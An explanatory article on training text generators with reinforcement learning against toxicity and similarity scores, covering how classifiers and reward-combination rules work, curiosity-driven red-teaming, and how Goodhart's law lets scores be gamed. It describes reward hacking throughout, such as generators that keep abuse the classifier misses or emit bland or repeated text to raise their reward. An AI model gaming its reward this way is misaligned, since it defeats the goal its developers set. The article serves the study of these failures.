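# Training text generators on toxicity and similarity scores: how the scores are gamed and how the scorer shapes the output

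## What are toxicity and similarity scores, and why train a generator on them?

A toxicity score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely people are to find a piece of text abusive or harmful. A similarity score measures how close two texts are, based on the words they share or on their meaning. Computers can score far more text than any team of human readers could. Researchers first used these scores to measure text and later began training language models on them. The model being trained is the generator (called the policy in papers on reinforcement learning). A scorer is any automatic system whose output is used as a reward during that training or to measure the result afterwards.

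Toxicity scores grew out of comment moderation. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free online service for scoring comments, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment sections. Academics adopted it too. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) counted 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw will shut the service down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody outside the company will then be able to rescore the texts behind a decade of published results.

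### From human labels to a score

To make a toxicity classifier, developers first have people read texts and mark each as toxic or not. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public dataset, contains more than 100,000 discussion comments from English Wikipedia, each rated by several crowdworkers as toxic or healthy. Developers then train a neural network on the labelled texts. The network takes in a comment and outputs a number, and training adjusts the network to bring that number closer to the human label. After enough rounds, it can score comments that nobody has labelled. Jigsaw trained the version of Perspective described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) on 38 million records, more of them in English than in any other language.

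The output looks like a probability, and people often read it as one. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains a Perspective score of 0.6 as meaning that six in ten raters would call the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that reading. They point out that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, the company normalises scores against a dataset that is half toxic, so a 0.6 reflects the model's confidence under an even split that real comment sections do not have. The score does not measure how many raters would agree or how bad the comment is, so when it is used as a training reward, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 does not mean that the text is half as harmful.

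Raters also disagree about what is toxic. Experts can settle the label for spam and phishing, but *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* treats toxicity as inherently subjective. Developers still usually merge the raters' verdicts into a single label per text.

### Rudeness, hate and hazards

Classifiers differ in what their makers asked raters to look for. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that tends to drive people out of a discussion. The service also has separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The labels are looser than the definition, because Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme let raters mark a comment toxic for rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone. The service scores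 text without considering the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, so a sentence gets the same score whether it is banter between friends or abuse of a stranger.

Hate-speech classifiers have a narrower target. Developers often build them by adding a classification layer to RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and training the whole model on labelled examples. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning from the Worst*, defining hate speech as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Over four rounds, twenty trained annotators wrote texts meant to fool the current model, and the team retrained the model on those texts. This produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. Accuracy on a separate set of functional tests rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last.

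Even trained annotators did not always agree. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.815 in the second round but only 0.55 in the third, when they modelled their entries on real hateful content and wrote more implicit abuse. The resulting classifier also departs slightly from the team's definition of hate, because they kept eleven older datasets in the training data whose labels covered general toxicity as well as hate.

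Llama Guard, from Meta, checks text against a list of hazards. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained the smallest version of Llama 2, a large language model, on prompts and responses that Meta's in-house testers had labelled under six headings: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The testers labelled 13,997 items; three quarters went into training and the rest into evaluation. The classifier receives the list and the conversation together and generates "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated. The probability of that first word serves as the score.

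User messages and assistant replies are checked separately, and the check on a reply takes the user's message into account. In the paper's example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger passes, but the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo fails as criminal planning. Tone matters little under these guidelines. When a user expresses an intent to self-harm, even a supportive reply is a violation if it doesn't link to health resources.

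Newer versions of Llama Guard keep the same design but cover more hazard categories. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes 14 categories, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes a successor that handles images as well as text. The two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* instead label content under whatever written policy the user supplies.

These instruments can give very different results for the same text. A complaint about a late train may contain enough swearing to raise its Perspective score, but it attacks no group and falls under none of Llama Guard's hazards. A polite sentence claiming that members of some group make bad neighbours is hate under Vidgen and colleagues' definition and arguably under Llama Guard's. Perspective may well score it low because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, it systematically misses hate that depends on background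 knowledge. Only Llama Guard would probably flag calm, accurate instructions for a burglary.

### How close are two texts?

The older way to compare texts is to count shared words. BLEU, which began as a measure of machine translation, measures the fractions of a candidate text's words and short runs of words that also occur in a reference text. If the reference is "the meeting was far too long" and the candidate is "the meeting was much too long", five of the candidate's six words occur in the reference. So do three of its five neighbouring pairs: "the meeting", "meeting was" and "too long". Averaging the two fractions by multiplying them and taking the square root gives √(5/6 × 3/5) = √0.5, or about 0.71. The usual version of BLEU also counts runs of three and four words and lowers the score of candidates that are too short.

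Counting shared words doesn't measure meaning. "The meeting was not too long" gets the same 0.71 in this small version of BLEU, although it means the opposite of the reference. "That session dragged on forever" is close in meaning to the reference but gets zero because the two share no words.

Sentence embeddings are meant to get past the wording. An embedding model turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and its training gives sentences of similar meaning arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows *a* and *b*:

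cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

To get the top of the fraction, we multiply each pair of matching numbers and add the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two made-up ones per sentence. If "the meeting was far too long" is at (3, 4) and "that session dragged on forever" is at (4, 3), the top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each arrow has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If "please water the plants" is at (4, −3), its cosine with the first sentence is 0, because the top is 12 − 12 = 0. Two arrows pointing in the same direction score 1.

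### Training a generator on a score

Ordinary training teaches a language model to imitate example texts. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on scores given to its own output, so it needs no examples of the right answer. *Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a model to rewrite abusive sentences politely.

The generator first writes several rewrites of the same sentence, picking words partly at random so that the rewrites differ. Scorers then give each rewrite a reward. Suppose four rewrites receive rewards of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The procedure subtracts the group's average (1.5) and divides by its standard deviation (about 0.22), which leaves roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. A small adjustment to the generator then makes the words of the two above-average rewrites more likely next time and the words of the other two less likely. The procedure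 repeats with another sentence. Every word in a rewrite gets the same credit, so the procedure doesn't identify which word raised the reward or whether it did so for a good reason.

Unconstrained, this loop would push the generator towards any text that scores well, including text no person would write. Researchers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the generator drifts from the model it started as. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.) In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the penalty for each word is a fixed weight times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and original probabilities. If the original model gave a word a 2% chance and the trained one gives it 20%, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm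 is about 2.3, so a weight of 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.23. A higher weight keeps the text natural but leaves the generator less room to learn the task.

Most of this work uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict how much reward a half-written text will receive, reinforces words that lead to more reward than predicted, and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in the worked case above, drops the extra network and instead compares each text's reward with the rewards of other texts written for the same prompt.

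### Four uses

Polite rewriting, also called detoxification, aims to remove the abuse from a sentence and keep its meaning. Training therefore rewards the generator for low toxicity and for similarity to the original. A generator can also learn from pairs of abusive sentences and polite rewrites, but people must write the rewrites, and the standard English set, ParaDetox, has only about 11,000 pairs. Yu and colleagues start with a fifth of its training pairs, then use reinforcement learning on the abusive sentences without their rewrites. Their tests of older systems show why one score would not be enough. A classifier passed DetoxLLM's output as non-toxic 95% of the time, but the output's average similarity to the original was only 59 out of 100. YOPO kept similarity at 89, and its output passed the toxicity check 82% of the time.

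A second line of work tries to make a model less toxic in general. There is no original text to preserve, so similarity is usually not scored. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, sentence openings known to draw toxic continuations, and rewarded low Perspective scores. They sampled four continuations per prompt, took the most toxic score from each four, and averaged those scores across prompts. The average fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one reward per text, and to 0.081 with a reward after every sentence. Perplexity, a rough measure of how unnatural a text looks to another language model, barely changed with a reward after every sentence (9.58 before, 9.77 after). Training lowered the Perspective scores, but Perspective also supplied the reward, so the result doesn't establish how human readers would have judged the texts.

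Other researchers train generators to produce more toxic text. Detectors learn from labelled examples, and toxic examples are scarce in most collections, so a generator can supply synthetic ones. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) alternates between two kinds of training step. The first lowers the cosine similarity between the generated text and the closest sentence in a pool of neutral ones. The second rewards text that another network classifies as a real example of the intended category. This is adversarial training, in which two networks learn against each other, and it uses neither PPO nor GRPO. The first step uses distance from neutral text as a loose measure of toxicity, since a sentence can be far from the neutral ones simply because it is about something else. The second network is meant to catch such cases. Across four hate-speech datasets, detectors trained with the added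 text did better on average than those trained with the other augmentation methods in the comparison.

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the faults. The generator writes prompts, a separate target model answers them, and training rewards the generator for answers with high toxicity scores. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) observed in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that a generator rewarded for toxicity alone settles on a handful of prompts that work and repeats them, leaving most of the target's faults unfound. They added a penalty for similarity to all the generator's earlier prompts, measured by both BLEU and the cosine similarity of embeddings. Their toxicity scorer was Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech classifier, so "toxic" in their results means abuse of groups more than rudeness.

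| Use | Toxicity score | Similarity score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite rewriting | Down, in the rewrite | Rewarded: closeness to the original keeps the meaning | Yu and colleagues |
| Less toxic open-ended text | Down, in the continuation | Usually absent | Wu and colleagues |
| Synthetic data for detectors | Up, in the generated text | Penalised: closeness to neutral text | Li and colleagues |
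| Red-teaming | Up, in the target model's reply | Penalised: closeness to earlier prompts | Hong and colleagues |

### The score and the goal

A Perspective score is a proxy reward, a number used to train the generator because what people actually want (a civil rewrite, a fault worth fixing) is too slow and expensive to judge thousands of times an hour. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. For example, a generator that answers every prompt with the same pleasant remark about the weather earns a nearly perfect score for low toxicity, and one that returns an abusive sentence unchanged earns a perfect similarity score. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

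Yu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the gap between score and goal exists even before anyone trains on the score. They rate each rewrite by a joint score, which multiplies its scores for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency. Human rewrites averaged 65.4 out of 100, and those of a model that had learned from human rewrites averaged 67.8. The separate scores suggest that the model came out ahead because it stayed closer to the original wording (a similarity of 85.8, against 77.3 for the people), even though it removed less of the toxicity (90.3% of its rewrites passed, against 95.5%). The joint score gives more credit for staying close to an abusive sentence than these writers thought right, and a generator trained on a similar reward has a reason to stay closer still.

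## How are the two scores combined into one reward?

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each text, so training a generator to produce polite and faithful rewrites requires combining the toxicity and similarity scores. The rule for combining them determines how much a gain on one score can make up for a loss on the other. Common rules are to add the scores, multiply them, or require one of them to meet a threshold.

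To compare the rules, suppose a generator has produced four rewrites of a rude sentence. The first drops the abuse and keeps the point. The second is an unchanged copy, the third is a bland sentence about something else, and the fourth is a near-copy that keeps the abuse in a form the classifier misses. Non-toxicity here means one minus the toxicity score.

### Adding the scores

A weighted sum gives non-toxicity a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and leaves the rest for similarity:

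reward = *w* × non-toxicity + (1 − *w*) × similarity

| Rewrite | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Sum, *w* = 0.5 | Sum, *w* = 0.8 | Sum, *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rewrite | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.850 | **0.880** | 0.890 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.280 | 0.190 |
| Bland unrelated sentence | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.570 | 0.822 | **0.906** |
| Near-copy with missed abuse | 0.85 | 0.97 | **0.910** | 0.874 | 0.862 |

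With equal weights the near-copy gets the highest reward, and with *w* at 0.9 the bland sentence does. The honest rewrite scores 0.05 higher than the near-copy on non-toxicity and 0.17 lower on similarity, so it gets a higher reward only if 0.05*w* is greater than 0.17(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be above about 0.77. It scores 0.09 lower than the bland sentence on non-toxicity and 0.65 higher on similarity, so *w* must also be below about 0.88. Another rude sentence would have a different range, or none, but training applies the same weight to all of them.

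Researchers mostly set such weights by hand. Much of this work comes from style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning. Detoxification is one kind of style transfer. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) adds up weighted scores for style, meaning and fluency. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, give the same three qualities weights of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, which they describe as heuristic.

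Even a well-chosen weight helps less than the table suggests, because GRPO scores each rewrite by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. At *w* = 0.8 the average reward is 0.714 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the honest rewrite scores roughly +0.66, the near-copy +0.64, the bland sentence +0.43 and the copy −1.73. The copy's low reward pulls the average down so far that this training step encourages the near-copy almost as strongly as the honest rewrite, and encourages the bland sentence too.

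A score's influence on training can also differ from its assigned weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that when GRPO trains on a sum, the score that varies most within a group has the most influence. Suppose nearly all the rewrites in a group pass the toxicity classifier, so their non-toxicity scores have a standard deviation of only 0.02, while their similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. With *w* = 0.8, the weighted standard deviations are 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for non-toxicity and 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 for similarity. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the final training signal has a correlation of about 0.93 with similarity and 0.37 with non-toxicity, even though non-toxicity has four times the weight.

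Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the trained model answered in English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained one's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers instead normalised each score within the group before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time. With this method, multiplying a score by five before normalisation has no effect, so designers have to apply any weights afterwards.

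### Multiplying the scores

If the reward is non-toxicity times similarity, the honest rewrite gets 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The copy drops to 0.10 and the bland sentence to 0.15, because a very low score on either side makes the product low. GRPO would now discourage both without anyone having to find the right weight. But the near-copy gets 0.85 × 0.97, or about 0.82, which is higher than the honest rewrite's reward.

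Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, explain why the product behaves this way. They treat each score as the probability that a text is good in one respect, so the product is the probability that it is good in both. In their example, one response beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on each of two qualities, and another does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Reward models often output log-odds instead of probabilities. Each response's log-odds add up to about 4.4, so training on that sum would favour neither. The product favours the balanced response, at 0.81 against 0.45. In practice they add the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks responses to the same prompt in the same order as the product.

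They tested this by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. A model trained on the plain sum usually became either less helpful or more harmful. Adding the logarithms gave larger joint improvements at every strength of KL penalty they tried, as measured by an evaluator model not used in training.

The argument assumes, as Wang and colleagues state, that for a given text the verdict on one quality is independent of the verdict on the other. That is doubtful for detoxification, because when abuse is part of a sentence's meaning, a reader who finds the meaning fully intact has probably found the abuse intact too. A simpler problem is that the near-copy's 0.85 is wrong. The classifier misses the abuse, and leaving it in raises the similarity score. Multiplication stops the generator from trading one score for the other, but it can't correct a wrong score.

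A product also doesn't show which of its parts is weak. Liu and May (2024), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, trained a model on pairs of better and worse rewrites, ranked by the product of style, similarity and fluency. Sometimes the "better" rewrite had the lower score on one of the three, and when this happened often, the trained model got worse at that quality. To fix this, they raised each score to its own power and recalculated the powers every round. Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *STEER*, used a similar product to train one model to write in eleven styles. Their algorithm sorts outputs into bands by reward and labels each output with its band, so that the finished model can be asked for top-band text. Scores rose noticeably more when each output had three labels, one per score, than when it had one label for the product.

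In the example, raising non-toxicity to the fourth power puts the honest rewrite just ahead of the near-copy, with 0.90⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 0.52 against 0.85⁴ × 0.97 ≈ 0.51. This works only because the classifier still scores the near-copy slightly lower on non-toxicity. If it had given the near-copy 0.92, the near-copy would lead on both scores, and no weights or powers could put the honest rewrite ahead. Nor could any other rule that increases the reward when either score rises.

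### Setting a pass mark

A designer can also stop increasing the reward for similarity above a threshold. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite English sentences to make them harder for software to translate, a harmless task with the same structure. A rewrite scored +0.5 if its similarity to the original was at least 0.70 and −0.5 if it was lower. The reward was a weighted sum of this score and scores for translation difficulty, length and grammar. In earlier versions, the similarity score kept rising as similarity approached 1, and the model made only minimal edits and collapsed sooner into repeating itself.

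With this rule, the honest rewrite, the copy and the near-copy in the example all get the same reward for similarity, and the bland sentence falls below the pass mark. The honest rewrite then wins on non-toxicity, by 0.90 to 0.85. If the classifier scored the near-copy at 0.92, the near-copy would win. The pass mark didn't prevent collapse in Zogaj and colleagues' experiment either. By step 3,500, their model had written the word pair "high high" 1,965 times across the dataset, while the most common pair in the original text occurred 29 times. They kept the version from step 2,000 instead.

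Other threshold rules keep increasing the reward as similarity rises above the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a reward of 0 up to a threshold τ and (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ) for a similarity *s* above it, reaching 1 for a perfect match. With τ at 0.70, the honest rewrite's 0.80 becomes 0.33 and the near-copy's 0.97 becomes 0.90. The gap between them grows from 0.17 to 0.57, so the rule favors copying more strongly, which is bad for training a detoxifier. The rule makes more sense in its original setting, where similarity is measured against a reference answer and copying the input has no special advantage.

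*Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a ceiling, so similarity counts only between a minimum and a maximum. Its reward gives credit for varied wording only if the text also meets the minimums for similarity and fluency. With a band from 0.70 to 0.95, only the honest rewrite in the example would get any credit for similarity, and it would have the higher reward even if the classifier gave the near-copy 0.92. The ceiling has an obvious drawback for detoxification, because some rude sentences need only one word removed, and the right rewrite may well score above the ceiling. A near-copy with a similarity of 0.94 would also still get credit for similarity.

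### The joint score

Researchers face the same problem again when they compare finished systems, since a system has hundreds of outputs and each output has several scores. The usual answer in detoxification is to work out the joint score of each sentence and then take the average, called J:

J = (1/*n*) × Σ style(*xᵢ*) × similarity(*xᵢ*) × fluency(*xᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of test sentences, and style means passing as non-toxic. J multiplies the scores for each sentence before averaging, and this order matters a lot. Suppose a system copies half its inputs and answers the rest with unrelated polite sentences, all of them fluent. If a copy scores 0 for style and 1 for similarity, and an unrelated sentence scores 1 and 0, the system averages 0.5 on both. Multiplying those averages gives 0.25, even though none of the outputs is an acceptable rewrite. J is 0 because the product for every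 sentence is 0.

In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) built a system to show how badly the field was evaluating style transfer. On a dataset of formal and informal sentences, it copied the input 40% of the time and otherwise output a random sentence in the target style. The geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of its average style, similarity and fluency scores was 58.9 out of 100, compared with 58.7 and 58.5 for two published systems. It did well largely because people had written every sentence it output, so its fluency averaged 89.1, compared with 52.5 and 53.7 for the published systems. On a second dataset, of Shakespeare and modern English, it beat only one of the two.

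When the scores were multiplied for each sentence and then averaged, the trivial system got only 7.3 on the formality data, against 20.0 and 18.6 for the other two systems. It scored above zero because the style classifier accepts a few copies and unrelated sentences still have some measured similarity. Of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, only five combined the scores at all, and only three measured absolute performance by combining them sentence by sentence.

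J is now standard in detoxification. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2023) uses it. According to *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), so does the 2025 round of the PAN shared task, a competition in which teams detoxify the same texts. But J is only as good as its scorers. When Dementieva and colleagues compared it with human ratings of Russian rewrites, the rank correlation was 0.106, barely better than none. It rose to 0.482 when they replaced the scorers but kept the formula. The new similarity scorer did better than the old one (0.244 against 0.124), but it agreed with the human ratings less than the new style and fluency scorers did. The 2025 competition uses the similarity measure they discarded for Russian, the cosine between LaBSE sentence embeddings.

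Most versions of J give each sentence either 1 or 0 for style and for fluency, and only similarity is a fraction. A rewrite that barely passes the toxicity classifier therefore counts as fully clean, and if it is also fluent, it contributes its similarity score to J. The near-copy would contribute 0.97 and the honest rewrite 0.80.

### A detoxifier trained on a sum and tested on J

Yu and colleagues trained on a weighted sum, λ × non-toxicity + similarity, and tested on J. They set λ to 5, which is equivalent to a weight *w* of about 0.83. For non-toxicity, they used the probability that a rewrite was non-toxic according to a classifier they had trained on the detoxification dataset itself. They measured similarity to the original with Sentence-BERT, a widely used embedding model.

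They started from two general-purpose models of seven to eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and sampled a fifth of ParaDetox's training pairs (2,186). Because some of the human rewrites had drifted far from their originals, they dropped pairs with a similarity below 0.5 and fine-tuned the models on the remaining 2,011. They then ran GRPO on all the abusive sentences in the training set, with four rewrites per sentence and a KL penalty to keep each model close to its fine-tuned version. They tested the models on 671 sentences, using a different toxicity classifier and a different embedding model from those in the reward.

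| System | Passed toxicity check (%) | Similarity | Fluent (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all pairs | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama, a fifth of the pairs, then GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on all pairs | 90.3 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 66.9 |
| Qwen, a fifth of the pairs, then GRPO | 93.7 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 68.3 |

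Compared with fine-tuning on all the pairs, GRPO raised the share of rewrites passing the toxicity check by about ten percentage points for Llama and three for Qwen, with little change in similarity. Fluency, which wasn't part of the reward, fell for both models. The early fine-tuning was also necessary. When Yu and colleagues skipped it and applied GRPO directly to Llama, J reached only 52.7, partly because the model refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 sentences.

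Both trained models beat the human rewrites on J, and Yu and colleagues suggest that such models could replace human annotators in building future datasets. The scores don't justify this on their own. Llama's pass rate and fluency are within half a point of the human figures, so practically all of its lead comes from similarity, as with the older model that outscored people. Llama may keep the meaning better than people do, or it may change too little. Human ratings of the rewrites could have settled which, but the paper reports none.

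The models did worse on unfamiliar text. On a second dataset, full of web addresses, usernames and emojis, only 71% of Llama's rewrites and 74% of Qwen's passed the toxicity check, although both models still had a higher J than their fully fine-tuned counterparts. On a third dataset, 89% and 91% passed. According to the paper, the models also handle implicit abuse poorly because the training data contained few examples of it.

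A comparison of different values of λ shows how much the weight mattered:

| λ | Equivalent *w* | Passed toxicity check (%) | Similarity | Fluent (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 92.9 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 85.5 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 95.2 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 67.3 |

Up to λ = 5, a larger weight raised non-toxicity and lowered similarity, as one would expect from a sum. Between 3 and 5, the pass rate rose about as much as similarity fell, so the better J at 5 came mostly from fluency. λ doesn't directly affect fluency, so the improvement may be partly luck. The row for λ = 5 is identical to the main test result, which suggests that the comparison used the same 671 sentences. If Yu and colleagues used this comparison to choose λ, the main result slightly overstates the model's performance.

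At λ = 7 the pass rate fell instead of rising. Yu and colleagues suggest that the classifier in the reward was more lenient than the one in the test and missed some subtle abuse. A rewrite containing such abuse would already have had a good score, so putting more weight on that score would not have trained the generator to remove it. The drop is only five sentences out of 671, which is weak evidence for any explanation, but the suggested fault is the same one that let the near-copy win.

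## Why does a score stop tracking harm when a model is trained on it?

The near-copy won because the classifier misjudged one text. All classifiers make mistakes, and in ordinary use a few among thousands of comments do limited damage. Training makes these mistakes matter more because it reinforces outputs whose wrong scores raise the reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

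Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a score can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. Searching for high scores is enough to cause two of them, because the search selects texts the scorer has misjudged and leads to texts unlike any it learned from. The other two occur when someone intervenes on a measure without understanding what causes it, or when other agents manipulate it for their own ends.

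### Picking out the errors

Suppose a team wants abusive examples for training a detector, and 1% of the texts its generator writes are abusive. A toxicity classifier gives its top score to 20% of the abusive texts and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 texts, 20 of the 100 abusive ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones get the top score. If the team keeps all 119, only about 17% of them are abusive.

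Selecting texts by score raised the share that are abusive from 1% to one in six. But the other five in six are harmless, even though the team's collection has a perfect average score. The same classifier would look excellent on a test set that was half abusive, because about 95% of the top-scoring texts would be real abuse.

Training on a score can work worse than filtering with it. A false alarm gets the same reward as real abuse, so once a generator produces only one harmless text with a top score, it cannot increase its reward further, even though it no longer produces any abuse.

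Manheim and Garrabrant's name for selecting errors is regressional Goodhart. In their simplest model the score is the true value plus random noise, so a text with a very high score probably owes part of it to luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when both parts follow a normal distribution:

expected true value above average = score above average × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

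If the true values and the noise vary equally, a text that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly mild, because texts with higher scores are still better on average. This kind of noise can't explain why further training sometimes makes the texts worse.

### Leaving familiar text

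A score can stop tracking harm through extremal Goodhart. The scorer learns a relationship from a limited range of examples, and training a generator to get high scores pushes its text outside that range. Sometimes the learned rule was only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes outside the range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

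Gao and colleagues give the example of a language-model scorer trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The scorer may learn that length is good in itself, and a generator trained on its scores will then keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Toxicity classifiers have the same weakness. They learn mostly from comments that people wrote, and few people write "high high" over and over, as Zogaj and colleagues' model did, so a classifier's score for such text is a guess. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than selection for noise because behaviour can change sharply.

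### When is a score hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average reward of a generator π. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two possible generators, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, a switch from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such conflict can occur, even though the reward still omits the kitchen.

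Ranking texts correctly is usually not enough when a scorer is used to train a language model, because the model chooses its words by probability and so produces a mix of texts. Suppose three texts have true values of 0, 0.6 and 1, and a scorer ranks them correctly but gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. One generator always writes the middle text, and another writes the best text 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. The second generator gets the higher average score, 0.55 against 0.50, but its true average is lower, 0.55 against 0.60. Toxicity scores can cause the same error, because the gaps between them don't correspond to differences in harm.

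Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If training can adjust a policy's probabilities freely, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies in that range exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same reward. No real toxicity classifier meets that standard. They call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts disagreements that may never arise in training, so a hackable score can still be safe to use for a while.

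*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer would want to know. A proxy that correlates with the true reward on the output of a base policy, here the generator before training, is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' version. In the selection example, a generator whose abusive output rises from 1% to 17% isn't reward hacking in this sense, but one that gets stuck on a single harmless false alarm is, because its abusive output falls to 0%.

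### How a rare exploit takes over

With a KL penalty of weight β, training aims for the highest value of the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the generator that achieves it:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model writes text *y*, and r(y) is the reward for that text. The formula works like a Bayesian update in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A small β makes the reward count as very strong evidence.

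In the earlier example with equal weights, the near-copy had a reward of 0.91 and the honest rewrite 0.85. Suppose the original model writes the honest rewrite 20 times as often as the near-copy. Training multiplies the ratio of near-copies to honest rewrites by exp(0.06/β), so the two become equally common when β = 0.06/ln 20, or about 0.02.

| β | Near-copy's odds multiplied by | Near-copies per 100 honest rewrites |
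|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 403 | about 2,000 |

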